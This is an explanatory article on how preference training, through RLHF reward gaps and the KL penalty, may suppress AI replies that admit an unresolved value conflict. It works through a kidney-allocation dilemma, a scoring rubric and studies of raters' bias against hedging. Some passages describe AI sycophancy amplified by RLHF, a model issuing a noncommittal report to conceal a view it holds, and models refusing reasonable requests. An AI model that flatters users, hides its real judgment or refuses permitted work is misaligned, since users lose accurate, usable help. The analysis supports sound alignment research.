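# Does Preference Training Punish Models for Reporting Unresolved Conflicts?

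## How preference training works and what a conflict report is

Preference training is a stage in making chat models. Developers collect judgments about which of two answers to the same question is better, then adjust the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. The judgments may come from people or other models. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually follows pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to follow instructions by imitating example answers.

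Developers need preferences most for questions that have no answer key. A program can check the solution to an equation but not which of two pieces of advice is wiser, so somebody has to compare them. In *Lecture 8* of a public course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes preferences as the tool for questions without a right answer.

Some questions have no right answer because the relevant considerations conflict. Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients whom it would suit equally well. Patient A is 28 and has no children. Patient B is 50 and is raising two young children. The hospital's rules require staff to consider age and dependents but include no method for weighing one against the other. A transplant coordinator asks a language model who should get the kidney. This dilemma is adapted from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which presented survey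 participants with similar hypothetical choices between patients described by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependents.

The model could give a decisive answer by committing to one patient. It could instead give a conflict report, naming the two considerations and saying that it cannot decide between them. If raters who see the two answers side by side tend to pick the decisive one, preference training discourages conflict reports. How strongly it does so depends on the steps between a rater's choice and the finished model.

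### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first collect comparisons, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a rater marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have a midpoint for ties. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, notes that early work at the AI company Anthropic used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint, and that developers reduce such ratings to a binary signal before training. A rater who finds the decisive answer and the conflict report equally good must still favor one on a scale without a midpoint. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer is only better than the alternative shown. A conflict report can therefore lose every comparison even if no rater thinks it is a bad answer.

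Next, developers fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score r. They nearly always use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores have an even chance of winning, and A's chance rises towards certainty as its lead grows. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the chances unchanged. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert derives the training rule from this, which is to adjust the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. By the same formula, if a share p of raters prefers A, the scores that fit best differ by ln(p/(1−p)).

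Preference training combines everything the raters cared about into one score, so candour about a conflict is scored together with helpfulness, tone and length. The classical justification for a single score is a 1947 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which requires, among other things, that a person can rank any two options or call them equal. Lambert argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold in RLHF, because preferences drift, depend on framing and have many dimensions. The ranking condition fails, for example, when a rater is torn between two patients and can neither rank them nor call them equal.

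In the last step, developers train the language model to maximize its average score minus a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a single high-scoring answer.

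### How a slight leaning can nearly remove a behaviour

This training goal has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues derive in full:

final probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. It cancels in the ratio of any two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies the odds between them by exp(gap/β), whatever other answers are available.

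Suppose that raters choose the decisive answer over the conflict report 60 times in 100. The reward gap is ln(60/40) = 0.405. With β = 0.1, which Rafailov and colleagues use as their default, the odds in favour of the decisive answer grow by a factor of exp(4.05), or about 58. If the model began by giving each answer half the time, it ends up giving the conflict report about 1.7% of the time. If raters split 55 to 45 instead, that figure is about 12%.

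The division by β does the damage. Starting from even odds, the final odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, which here means the tenth power. The same calculation for other splits and other values of β gives these final shares of conflict reports, always from a start of 50%:

| Raters preferring the decisive answer | Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
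| 51% | 0.040 | 40% | 48% | 49% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 12% | 40% | 45% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 1.7% | 31% | 40% |
| 70% | 0.847 | 0.02% | 16% | 30% |

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for a summarization task, so the middle column is realistic too. The last column reproduces the raters' own split, which requires both β = 1 and a model that starts evenly split between the answers. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) single out this special case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They also show that with no penalty at all, a 51 to 49 split is enough for the model to give the majority's answer every time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states the general result that, without the penalty, all the probability goes to the top-scoring answer.

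A 60 to 40 split is mild. Two raters drawn from such a population would disagree 48% of the time, whereas Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early RLHF projects. The assumption of an even start, however, favors the conflict report. If the model wrote conflict reports only 5% of the time before training, training on the 60 to 40 split would reduce them to about 0.09%.

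These figures are idealized because they assume that the reward model fits the raters' percentages exactly and that training runs to the optimum. Real reward models learn from limited data and apply what they learn from some prompts to others. Developers also often stop training early, which Xiao and colleagues say softens the effect without removing its cause. The example also treats each reply as one fixed text, but a conflict report can be worded in thousands of ways, each with its own score.

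*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies agreement with a user's false beliefs, but its mathematics applies to any behaviour that an answer either has or lacks. Under light training, the behaviour becomes more common if answers that show it score higher on average than answers that do not. Even if most raters prefer answers that show it, those answers can score lower on average, because a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many narrow ones. A few conflict reports that raters find excellent could therefore offset many narrow losses, and a few that they find useless could offset many narrow wins.

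Shapira and colleagues also tested the formula's predicted direction on real reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, the reward model scored agreement above correction. They then had a model write several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers produced more agreement on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less on the others. So reward gaps shift behaviour in the direction the formula predicts, at least for agreement with factual errors, but the test did not measure the size of the effect on conflict reports.

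Nobody seems to have a good figure for the size of the bias in a production system. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to a different suspected bias, the effect of stress on raters. A shift from 50% to 53% gives a reward gap of about 0.12, which at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds by 3.3. The paper notes that the magnitude in actual RLHF systems remains to be measured. Still, the arithmetic shows that a bias too slight to notice in a sample of ratings can nearly remove a behaviour, and experiments with human raters have found a bias against hedged wording.

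Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which keeps the same objective and optimum but skips the separate reward model. They rearrange the solution above so that an answer's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its final probability to its starting probability, plus a term that depends only on the question. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so developers can train the language model directly on the comparisons.

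The other variant, AI feedback, replaces the human rater with an AI judge, a general language model prompted to compare answers. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, attributes its spread to lower cost, faster collection and the arrival of models reliable enough to judge answers. In Constitutional AI, an influential version, the judge works from a written list of principles. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning says that many developers still send hard or sensitive cases to people, and the kidney question could well be one of them. AI feedback changes whose leaning enters the reward, but training treats that leaning the same way.

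### Six replies to the kidney question

A conflict report is easy to confuse with other answers that sound unsure or fail to choose. Here are six replies to the coordinator:

| Type | Reply |
| --- | --- |
| Decisive answer | "Give it to Patient A, who has more years of life to gain." |
| Hedged answer | "I'm not sure, but Patient A is probably the better choice, with more years of life to gain." |
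| Balanced answer | "Some would favour Patient A, who is younger. Others would favour Patient B, who has two children to raise." |
| Clarifying question | "Does your hospital have a precedent for weighing dependents against age?" |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on who should receive an organ." |
| Conflict report | "Age favours Patient A and the children favour Patient B. Your rules count both and rank neither. I have tried to weigh them and cannot decide between the two." |

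The hedged answer makes the same choice as the decisive one, and a coordinator in a hurry could act on either. The balanced answer lists the same considerations as the conflict report but presents them as other people's positions. A model that was withholding a firm view could write the same answer. The clarifying question is useful if a precedent exists, but it only postpones the problem if the coordinator has already explained that the rules and past cases don't cover the situation. The refusal gives no reason that is relevant to these two patients.

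None of the last four replies makes a choice, so a study that counts abstentions (answers that decline to pick, for whatever reason) would count them together. But a rater who dislikes the refusal because it is unhelpful might be content with the conflict report, which at least tells the coordinator where the difficulty is.

### Doubt, disagreement and indecision

Behind such replies lie three different situations, which discussions of uncertainty in language models often run together.

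The first is doubt about facts. For example, the model may not know how many years each patient would gain from the kidney. A better study could supply the number, and researchers could then compare the model's stated confidence with the truth.

Disagreement between people differs from conflict within one person because it doesn't require anyone to be in doubt. A hospital committee, for example, might split seven to five with every member certain.

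Finally, an adviser may know every relevant fact and answer to no committee, but still be unable to weigh a patient's youth against two children's need for a parent. A conflict report expresses this inability.

McElfresh and colleagues distinguish conflict from two other causes of indecision, which are a near-tie between the options and a dislike (or liking) of both. In their model of conflict, a person compares the patients feature by feature, and the case for a patient is only as strong as that patient's worst comparison. Patient A does worst on dependents and Patient B on age, so neither case is strong and the person stays undecided. Making Patient A a year younger would break a near-tie, but it would not resolve the conflict, because A would still do worst on dependents.

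Their pilot experiment also shows that a forced choice conceals indecision. They gave 15 kidney questions to two groups. The 60 people in one group had to pick a patient, and the 62 in the other could choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin in 275 of 930 responses, about 30%. If indecision were just a toss-up between equals, splitting those responses evenly between the patients should have reproduced the first group's results. But the split gave the more popular patient 77% of the vote, compared with 83% when people had to choose. Leaving out the undecided responses gave 89%, which also did not match. The coin option does not show why a person was undecided, so the experiment measures indecision in general, not just conflict.

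*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models similar dilemmas and measured disagreement and indecision separately. Among people, 17% of responses went against the majority's choice of patient, compared with between 0.2% and 6% for eight models. People also chose a coin flip far more often than the models, which rarely did so when given the option. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current. The study did not test the same models before preference training, so it cannot show that this training made them so decisive.

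Most published studies measure doubt about facts or disagreement between people. Dickerson and colleagues similarly observe that ethical trade-offs in medical AI have received less attention than factual uncertainty. The published results apply only partly to conflict reports, because a hedged answer to a factual question still contains an answer, while a conflict report may leave the choice open. If raters mark down hedged answers because they dislike doubtful wording, they should mark down conflict reports too. But if they mostly dislike that a response makes no choice, studies of hedging will understate the penalty for conflict reports.

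## Deciding which conflict reports deserve reward

A low score for a conflict report may be correct. If the hospital's rules put dependents ahead of age, the kidney should go to Patient B, and a model that reported an unresolved conflict would have misread the rules. Anyone testing for a bias against conflict reports therefore needs a standard for judging which ones deserve reward. The natural starting point is what developers have published about how they want their models to behave.

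### What developers ask for

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic asks for calibrated uncertainty, which means expressing as much confidence as the evidence supports and no more, and criticizes deliberately vague or noncommittal answers.

Calibration is a reason to reward the conflict report, though a less direct one than it is for rewarding "I'm 70% sure" on a factual question. No later discovery could show that "Patient A" was correct, so the model has no probability to estimate. But it can be right or wrong about whether the hospital's rules determine an answer, and a bare "Give it to Patient A" suggests that they do.

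The objection to vagueness is harder to apply. The balanced answer is the most likely to be vague in the way Anthropic objects to, since it may conceal a firm view. In the conflict report, the model says plainly where it stands. But if the model actually leaned towards Patient A and wrote the report to stay out of trouble, the report would be the kind of noncommittal answer Anthropic objects to. A grader who sees only the text could not distinguish it from an honest report, because the wording would be the same.

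When Anthropic announced the constitution, it wrote that it wants Claude to show skill and judgment in real decisions, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement. That does not settle whether good judgment on the kidney question means choosing a patient.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, one aim of the revision is good judgment in situations that a model's instructions don't explicitly address, such as the kidney question. The new version's five core values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes being truthful about uncertainty, and that supporting human agency means strengthening people's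 ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

Both of those favour a conflict report, as does a passage from OpenAI's new Model Spec that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and against one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model may raise considerations and help the user reflect, but it should not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

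Other parts of the Spec count against a conflict report. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model can take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively. "Who should get the kidney?" is arguably a request to take a side. Faithfulness to the coordinator's intent also favors taking a side, since the coordinator has a kidney to allocate and little time to do it.

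The Spec's best-known method for handling conflicts, the chain of command, is of little help here. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's fixed rules at the top, then OpenAI's adjustable rules, then developers, then users, then defaults that context can override. A higher instruction overrides a lower one, and a later message overrides an earlier one at the same level. If two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the new version. The hierarchy determines whose instruction wins, but the hospital's two considerations come from the same source with the same authority, and nobody has told the model to ignore either.

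Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions, complains that many of the new worked examples have overdetermined answers and don't show the model what to do in hard cases, so they do little to fill the gap. A grader using the Spec would thus find general support both for candour about a conflict and for giving people what they ask for, but little guidance on how to weigh one against the other.

### What happens when principles collide

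In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested such trade-offs. They drew random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write user requests that set the values in each pair against each other. They added versions in which the user already leaned towards one side. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and a Claude model rated each answer from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it).

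Of more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced a significant difference between at least two models. In over 70,000, the models diverged much more widely, with some favouring a value that others opposed. One request was about whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than wealthy urban ones. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for the lower price, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. In a summary of the work, Zhang and colleagues say this question has no objectively correct answer, so a model must either choose or say it is uncertain.

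The study did not count how often models said they couldn't choose. Such a conflict report would presumably land near the middle of the study's scale, along with balanced answers and some refusals. The study is therefore evidence about how models choose when values conflict, but provides little evidence about how often they admit that they can't.

Its findings on grading carry over better. The researchers gave three AI judges the full OpenAI Model Spec of the time and asked whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. They were most interested in requests on which all five models failed by majority vote, since a request that defeats every model may point to a fault in the rules:

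| Requests tested | All five models fail |
| --- | --- |
| Random sample | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 5.1% |

Within the set chosen for disagreement among OpenAI's models, the rate rose from 0.7% where they disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. Zhang and colleagues then read examples and found two kinds of problem. Some rules contradicted each other. When a risky question had a possible research use, answering it broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to assume the user's best intentions. Other rules were open to interpretation. On another question about pricing by income, one answer stressed fairness and another the market, and the researchers judged that both broke the rules to keep an objective point of view and have no agenda.

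A conflict report could help with the pricing question because it would take neither side, so it might comply where both decisive answers failed. It would help much less with the risky request, where the conflict is over the model's own conduct, because "I can't decide whether to help you" is in practice a refusal.

The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% as problematic, compared with about 36% for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements came from reading the rules differently rather than from oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out those topics sacrificed accuracy. Two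 graders could disagree in the same way about a balanced answer that doesn't mention that the model has a view.

Compliance is also a coarse measure. When a user asked how to build weapons for self-defence, every OpenAI model declined and passed, though only some offered safe alternatives. A grader who only checks for broken rules could likewise pass both the bare refusal to the transplant coordinator and a careful conflict report, in which case training would not favour the report.

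The twelve models are no longer current and OpenAI has since revised the Spec, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues also caution that they relied heavily on Claude models as judges and that gaps in a specification are probably not the only reason models diverge. These limitations don't much weaken the practical lesson that "Does the answer follow the developer's rules?" is too loose a standard for conflict reports.

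### The case against a single answer

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) offers a more principled reason for favouring conflict reports. The trilemma is named after the CAP theorem about distributed computer systems: when the network between a system's machines breaks, the system must either refuse some requests or risk giving inconsistent replies. Venugopal proposes that a language model faces a similar choice when a question is underdetermined, meaning that the facts and premises supplied allow more than one answer.

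The argument uses three strict definitions. An answer is correct if it follows from the premises. It is unbiased if it prefers no option without support from the premises, so bias here includes preferences that have nothing to do with social prejudice. It is decisive if it names one of the options. When a question has two possible answers and the premises support neither over the other, a decisive reply is biased because it must name one anyway. It also cannot be correct, because neither option follows from the premises. The model can make one of them follow only by adding a criterion, which is the model's own if the user didn't supply it.

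Venugopal's main example is a scholarship. Student A has a grade average of 9.5 and moderate financial need, while Student B has 8.7 and severe need. One could score each student as

α × grades + (1 − α) × need

where α is the weight on grades, between 0 and 1. A high α selects Student A and a low α selects Student B, but nothing in the question fixes α.

The choice of units also matters. If the student who ranks higher on each measure gets 1 and the other gets 0, Student A wins whenever α is above 0.5. If grades count as a fraction of 10, and moderate and severe need count as 0.5 and 1, Student A wins only when α is above about 0.86. So even a user who said "weight them equally" would not have settled the question. Similarly, "Give it to Patient A" depends on an exchange rate between years of life and dependent children that the coordinator never sees.

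The argument is nearly true by definition, since strict non-bias forbids naming an option and decisiveness requires it. It is useful because it shows where the weighting enters. As a grading standard, the definitions have two weaknesses. First, almost every question is underdetermined if only the stated premises count. If one patient's body would certainly reject the kidney and the coordinator forgot to mention any rule about that, reporting a conflict would be absurd, so graders have to allow ordinary background knowledge. Second, a refusal scores as well as the most careful conflict report, because both are correct and unbiased by Venugopal's definitions and neither is decisive.

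The main objection, though, is practical, because the coordinator needs a decision. A donor kidney survives only a day or two outside the body, somebody will receive it, and an answer of "I cannot decide" leaves the coordinator with the whole problem. On this view, a decisive answer with a hidden weighting may be better than an impartial answer that nobody can use.

Venugopal largely accepts this and suggests relaxing all three requirements. A conditional answer, such as "if merit comes first, choose A; if need comes first, choose B", is correct given its conditions and hides nothing. Under the proposed policy, the model would answer directly when only one answer fits, ask for clarification when no criterion is available, answer conditionally when several criteria are plausible, and recommend an option with stated assumptions when the user needs a decision. The last three conditions can all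 hold at once, as they do for the kidney, so the policy lists good responses but doesn't determine which one the model should give.

Conditional answers and stated defaults serve the coordinator better than a report that stops at "I cannot decide". They are also compatible with reporting a conflict, since a model can say that it can't rank the considerations and then explain what follows from each ranking. Stated defaults need more care, because the coordinator may adopt one under time pressure without noticing the assumption behind it. Also, one model advises many hospitals, so its default could quietly become the policy at all of them. There is some basis for that worry, since Dickerson and colleagues found that language models dissented from the majority's choice of patient far less often than people did.

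So the objection holds against bare indecision, but it doesn't refute the case against hidden weightings. A good reply can leave a conflict undecided if it helps the user get closer to a choice, or it can choose if it shows what the choice depends on.

### Undecided is different from equal

A model that can't choose might call the two patients equally good. Venugopal warns that this may itself be an unsupported claim. Philosophers check such claims with the small-improvement test, which appears in Joseph Raz's and Ruth Chang's work on options that are hard to compare.

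Suppose the two patients are equally good candidates. If youth counts in a patient's favour, Patient A would be a slightly better candidate at 27 than at 28, with nothing else changed. Since Patient A at 28 is exactly as good a candidate as Patient B, Patient A at 27 must be a better one. Many people who felt torn at first will not accept that, because they feel just as torn as before. If they are right, the original two were not equally good candidates.

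Raz held that when neither option is better and they aren't equal, they are incomparable, so that none of the usual relations holds between them. Chang argues that they may stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being on a par. A third possibility is that one patient really is better and nobody can tell which. Similarly, someone who lifts two heavy suitcases may be unable to tell which weighs more, even after a coin is added to one, although one may well be heavier. So a deadlock that survives a small improvement shows that the person had no good grounds for calling the options equal, but it doesn't prove that they are incomparable.

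Graders don't need to decide which of these accounts is correct, because on any of them "I cannot decide between them" can be true and "they are equally good" is unwarranted. The difference affects what the coordinator does next. Any small advantage, such as one extra week on the waiting list, would be a sensible way to break a tie, but resolving a conflict requires the hospital to decide how much age and dependents should count.

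Graders can also use the test to probe a model. A real conflict should persist through a one-year change in age, but not through every possible change. If Patient B's children were a month from adulthood, the case for Patient B would be much weaker, and a model that still gave the same report would probably not be weighing the patients' cases at all.

### A numerical reward can put the conflict report first

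This might seem to rule out any training method based on scores, because two numbers are always either equal or ranked and so can't represent options that are neither. If a hospital gave two patients a score of 7 each, then raised Patient A's score to 7.1 for being a year younger, Patient A would rank higher.

But a reward model scores answers, including "I cannot decide between them," so it can rank the answers even when the patients can't be ranked. It could give the conflict report a 2 and each decisive answer a 1. If Patient A were a year younger, the score for "Give it to Patient A" might rise to 1.1, but the conflict report would still rank first.

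Training would then favour the conflict report. At β = 0.1, a 60 to 40 split for the report multiplies its odds by about 58, just as the opposite split did for the decisive answer. A model that initially wrote conflict reports 5% of the time would write them about 75% of the time at the optimum.

Any penalty on conflict reports must therefore come from the raters' judgments or the reward model fitted to them, not from the algorithm. Raters may prefer a quick answer, or their instructions may not cover unsettled questions. Even with good judgments, a reward model could learn from thousands of factual questions that "I cannot decide" usually signals ignorance, and then give that answer the same low score on the kidney question. Distinguishing these causes requires examples that someone has already graded by a clear standard.

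### A rubric for the kidney question

Four questions cover most of what separates a good conflict report from a bad one:

1. Is the conflict real?
2. Does the reply name the considerations on each side?
3. Does it state what the facts and rules do settle?
4. Does the reader learn what would decide the matter?

The first determines whether a conflict report can receive any reward. If the facts, the rules and ordinary background knowledge settle the answer, the report receives none, however well written it is. Public controversy alone does not make a report eligible. Zhang and colleagues describe vaccine safety as increasingly politicized, and they fault OpenAI's models for refusing to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Whether or not that refusal was right, the evidence on vaccines settles the underlying question, and a model that claimed to be torn over it would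 deserve a low score for false balance.

The three AI judges disagreed often, so it seems wise to decide whether each test question is settled before anyone grades the replies. Otherwise graders will mix their views on the question with their views on the reply.

The other three questions can earn a point each, with half a point for partial success. The kidney question passes the gate, because the hospital's rules leave the weighting open. The table below scores the six replies to the coordinator and adds two new ones. The first is a stated default:

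"Your rules do not rank age against dependents. If you must choose now, I would go by years of life gained, which favours Patient A. If your hospital puts dependents first, I would choose Patient B."

The second is a fuller conflict report:

"The kidney suits both patients equally well, and your rules require you to consider both age and dependents. Age favours Patient A and the children favour Patient B. I cannot decide between them. A rule on how to weigh age against dependents would settle it. If you have none, your ethics committee could set one."

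| Reply | Considerations named | Settled part stated | What would decide | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decisive answer | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Hedged answer | ½ | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Balanced answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original conflict report | 1 | ½ | 0 | 1½ |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stated default | 1 | ½ | 1 | 2½ |
| Fuller conflict report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

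The original conflict report scores lower than the clarifying question. It explains that the rules count both considerations without ranking them, but it omits the medical match and gives the coordinator nothing to do next. The clarifying question asks about a precedent, which could decide the matter. Once the coordinator has replied that no precedent exists, asking again would earn only 1 point, and the report would score higher.

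If the stated default mentioned the medical match, the choice between it and the fuller report would depend on whether the committee can meet before the kidney spoils. If it can, the fuller report is better because it leaves the weighting to the people with the authority to set it. If it can't, the default is more useful.

The original report gets no reward for the phrase "I have tried to weigh them", because a grader can't tell from the text whether it's true, and a model could learn to add it to every reply.

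Each unsettled question should be paired with a version that the rules settle, so that the reward doesn't encourage indecision on every question. Adding one sentence to the hospital's rules, saying that dependents take priority over age, is enough to settle the kidney question. "Give it to Patient B, who is raising two children" then deserves full marks, and the fuller conflict report, which scored 3 on the original question, scores 0.

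## How human raters judge hedged, balanced and undecided answers

The people who supply preference data may never have seen a rubric like this one, and their own tastes may differ from it. Nobody seems to have published a test in which raters choose between a conflict report and a decisive answer. The closest available evidence is about hedged answers to factual questions, balanced answers about politics, refusals, and human advisers who admit doubt or agonize over a choice.

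### Hedges in public preference data

In an early study, *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four public preference datasets for phrases that weaken a claim, such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and phrases that strengthen one, such as "I'm 100% certain it's". Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of the texts they chose. Each comparison has one rejected and one chosen text, so raters chose about 47% of the hedged texts. They chose texts with confident phrases at nearly the same rate, 48%, since those phrases appeared in 2.95% of rejected texts and 2.72% of chosen ones.

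In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones. They also chose plain texts 9% more often than confident ones. Compared with plain text, saying "I'm certain" reduced a text's appeal about as much as saying "I'm not sure", so raters may have penalized hedges partly because they dislike any remark about confidence. The 8% gap between hedged and confident texts, which both include such remarks, is better evidence that raters dislike doubt itself.

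Hedged texts may also have been worse answers. When Zhou and colleagues put multiple-choice questions to nine language models, the confidently worded answers were right 53% of the time and the hedged ones 32%. A rater who couldn't check the facts would have had good reason to pick the confident answer. The counts from the preference datasets don't show whether raters reasonably took hedges as a sign of a wrong answer or were prejudiced against them.

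Raters prefer plain texts to hedged ones only slightly, but training can amplify that preference. A model that hedges half the time before training at β = 0.1 ends up hedging 28% of the time if "9% less often" means that raters chose 91 hedged texts for every 100 plain ones. It ends up hedging 14% of the time if the phrase means a gap of nine percentage points, with hedged texts chosen 45.5% of the time and plain ones 54.5%.

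Zhou and colleagues also tested a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant that was trained on these datasets. They had it score opening phrases, such as "I think it's", for answers to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings averaged 4.03, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that raters would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time, far more often than real raters did.

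The probe is too narrow to show that the reward model turned a slight human leaning into a near-certainty. The model was scoring sentence fragments that contained no answer, and it may have seen little text like them. Capital cities are also the subject on which a low score for doubt is easiest to defend. The capital of Mauritania is a known fact, and an assistant that has to guess it is less useful than one that doesn't. The kidney question, by contrast, has no factual answer that the model could fail to know.

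Hedges do help people who have to act on an answer. In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people in the United States hard trivia questions about capitals and only the beginning of an AI assistant's reply. When the reply opened with a hedge, about 90% chose to look the answer up. When it opened confidently, about 90% relied on the assistant. A plain opening had the same effect as a confident one, so people treated the absence of a hedge as a sign of certainty.

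Further groups of 25 played 50 rounds with feedback, gaining a point for relying on a right answer and losing one for relying on a wrong answer. When hedges always came with wrong answers and confident phrases with right ones, players made the correct decision 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers early on. Those players averaged 76% in the early rounds and 86% later, even though the assistant's wording had become reliable by then. A group that instead saw five hedged right answers recovered to 98%.

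So a rater who marks down accurate hedges is removing information that users can use well. It is unclear how far this applies to conflict reports. The players could look up a capital, but the coordinator can't look up how much a patient's youth should count against two children. The nearest equivalent would be asking the ethics committee, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether a conflict report would prompt anyone to do that.

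### How tone affects what raters notice

Raters prefer assertive answers partly because they find fewer mistakes in them. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five language models to summarize news articles, write product descriptions and give how-to instructions. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative or "cautious, defensive and uncertain". One group of crowdworkers then scored overall quality, another looked for errors, and a third rated how assertive each answer was. The researchers also checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

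Among answers written with no instruction about tone, crowdworkers found factual errors in 4.3% and the researchers found them in 20.3%. The figures were 7.1% and 12.5% for cautious answers, and 2.2% and 24.6% for assertive ones. The researchers therefore found errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found them less than a third as often. The crowdworkers had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

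Overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since raters may perceive good answers as more assertive. The cautious answers also had real faults. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model in its cautious mode said it knew little about it and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. Raters could have given that reply a low score for failing to answer the question, without being biased against doubt.

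None of these tasks involved a conflict between values, so their results apply directly only to factual hedging. In the kidney question, the likely parallel to a missed factual error is a hidden weighting. "Give it to Patient A, who has more years of life to gain" contains no factual error, but it assumes a particular weighting of years against children. If assertive wording makes people less likely to question a claim about gin, it could also make them less likely to ask where that weighting came from.

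In an earlier experiment in the same work, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each of ten faults lowered an answer's overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, far more than factual errors did. A conflict report also leaves the choice open, and crowdworkers who read "I cannot decide between them" as a refusal would presumably penalize it heavily too.

A result in their appendix is more hopeful. Crowdworkers who first checked an answer for specific errors gave overall scores that tracked those errors more closely than the scores of people who didn't. So what raters look for first affects what they reward. A developer who wants raters to notice whether a question is settled could try asking them whether it is before they compare the answers.

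### A recent check on questions with no right answer

Direct replications of these two studies are hard to find, but *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) comes close to repeating Zhou and colleagues' measurement. Its method identifies what raters favour without anyone choosing the features in advance. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder breaks down the differences between paired answers into a few recurring features, and a language model describes each in words. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

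Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. What remains is closer to the kidney question than trivia about capitals. These are some of the results, with changes in win rate in percentage points:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
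| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| PRISM | Won't give a personal opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone and avoids partisan language | +9 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
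| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, which Zhou and colleagues also used, so the first row is not wholly independent evidence. It suggests a larger penalty than they found. If the 14-point gap means that raters split 57 to 43, a model that began by giving both kinds of answer equally often would give the less preferred kind about 6% of the time after training at β = 0.1. But the feature combines expressing uncertainty with deflecting, and a good conflict report does only the first.

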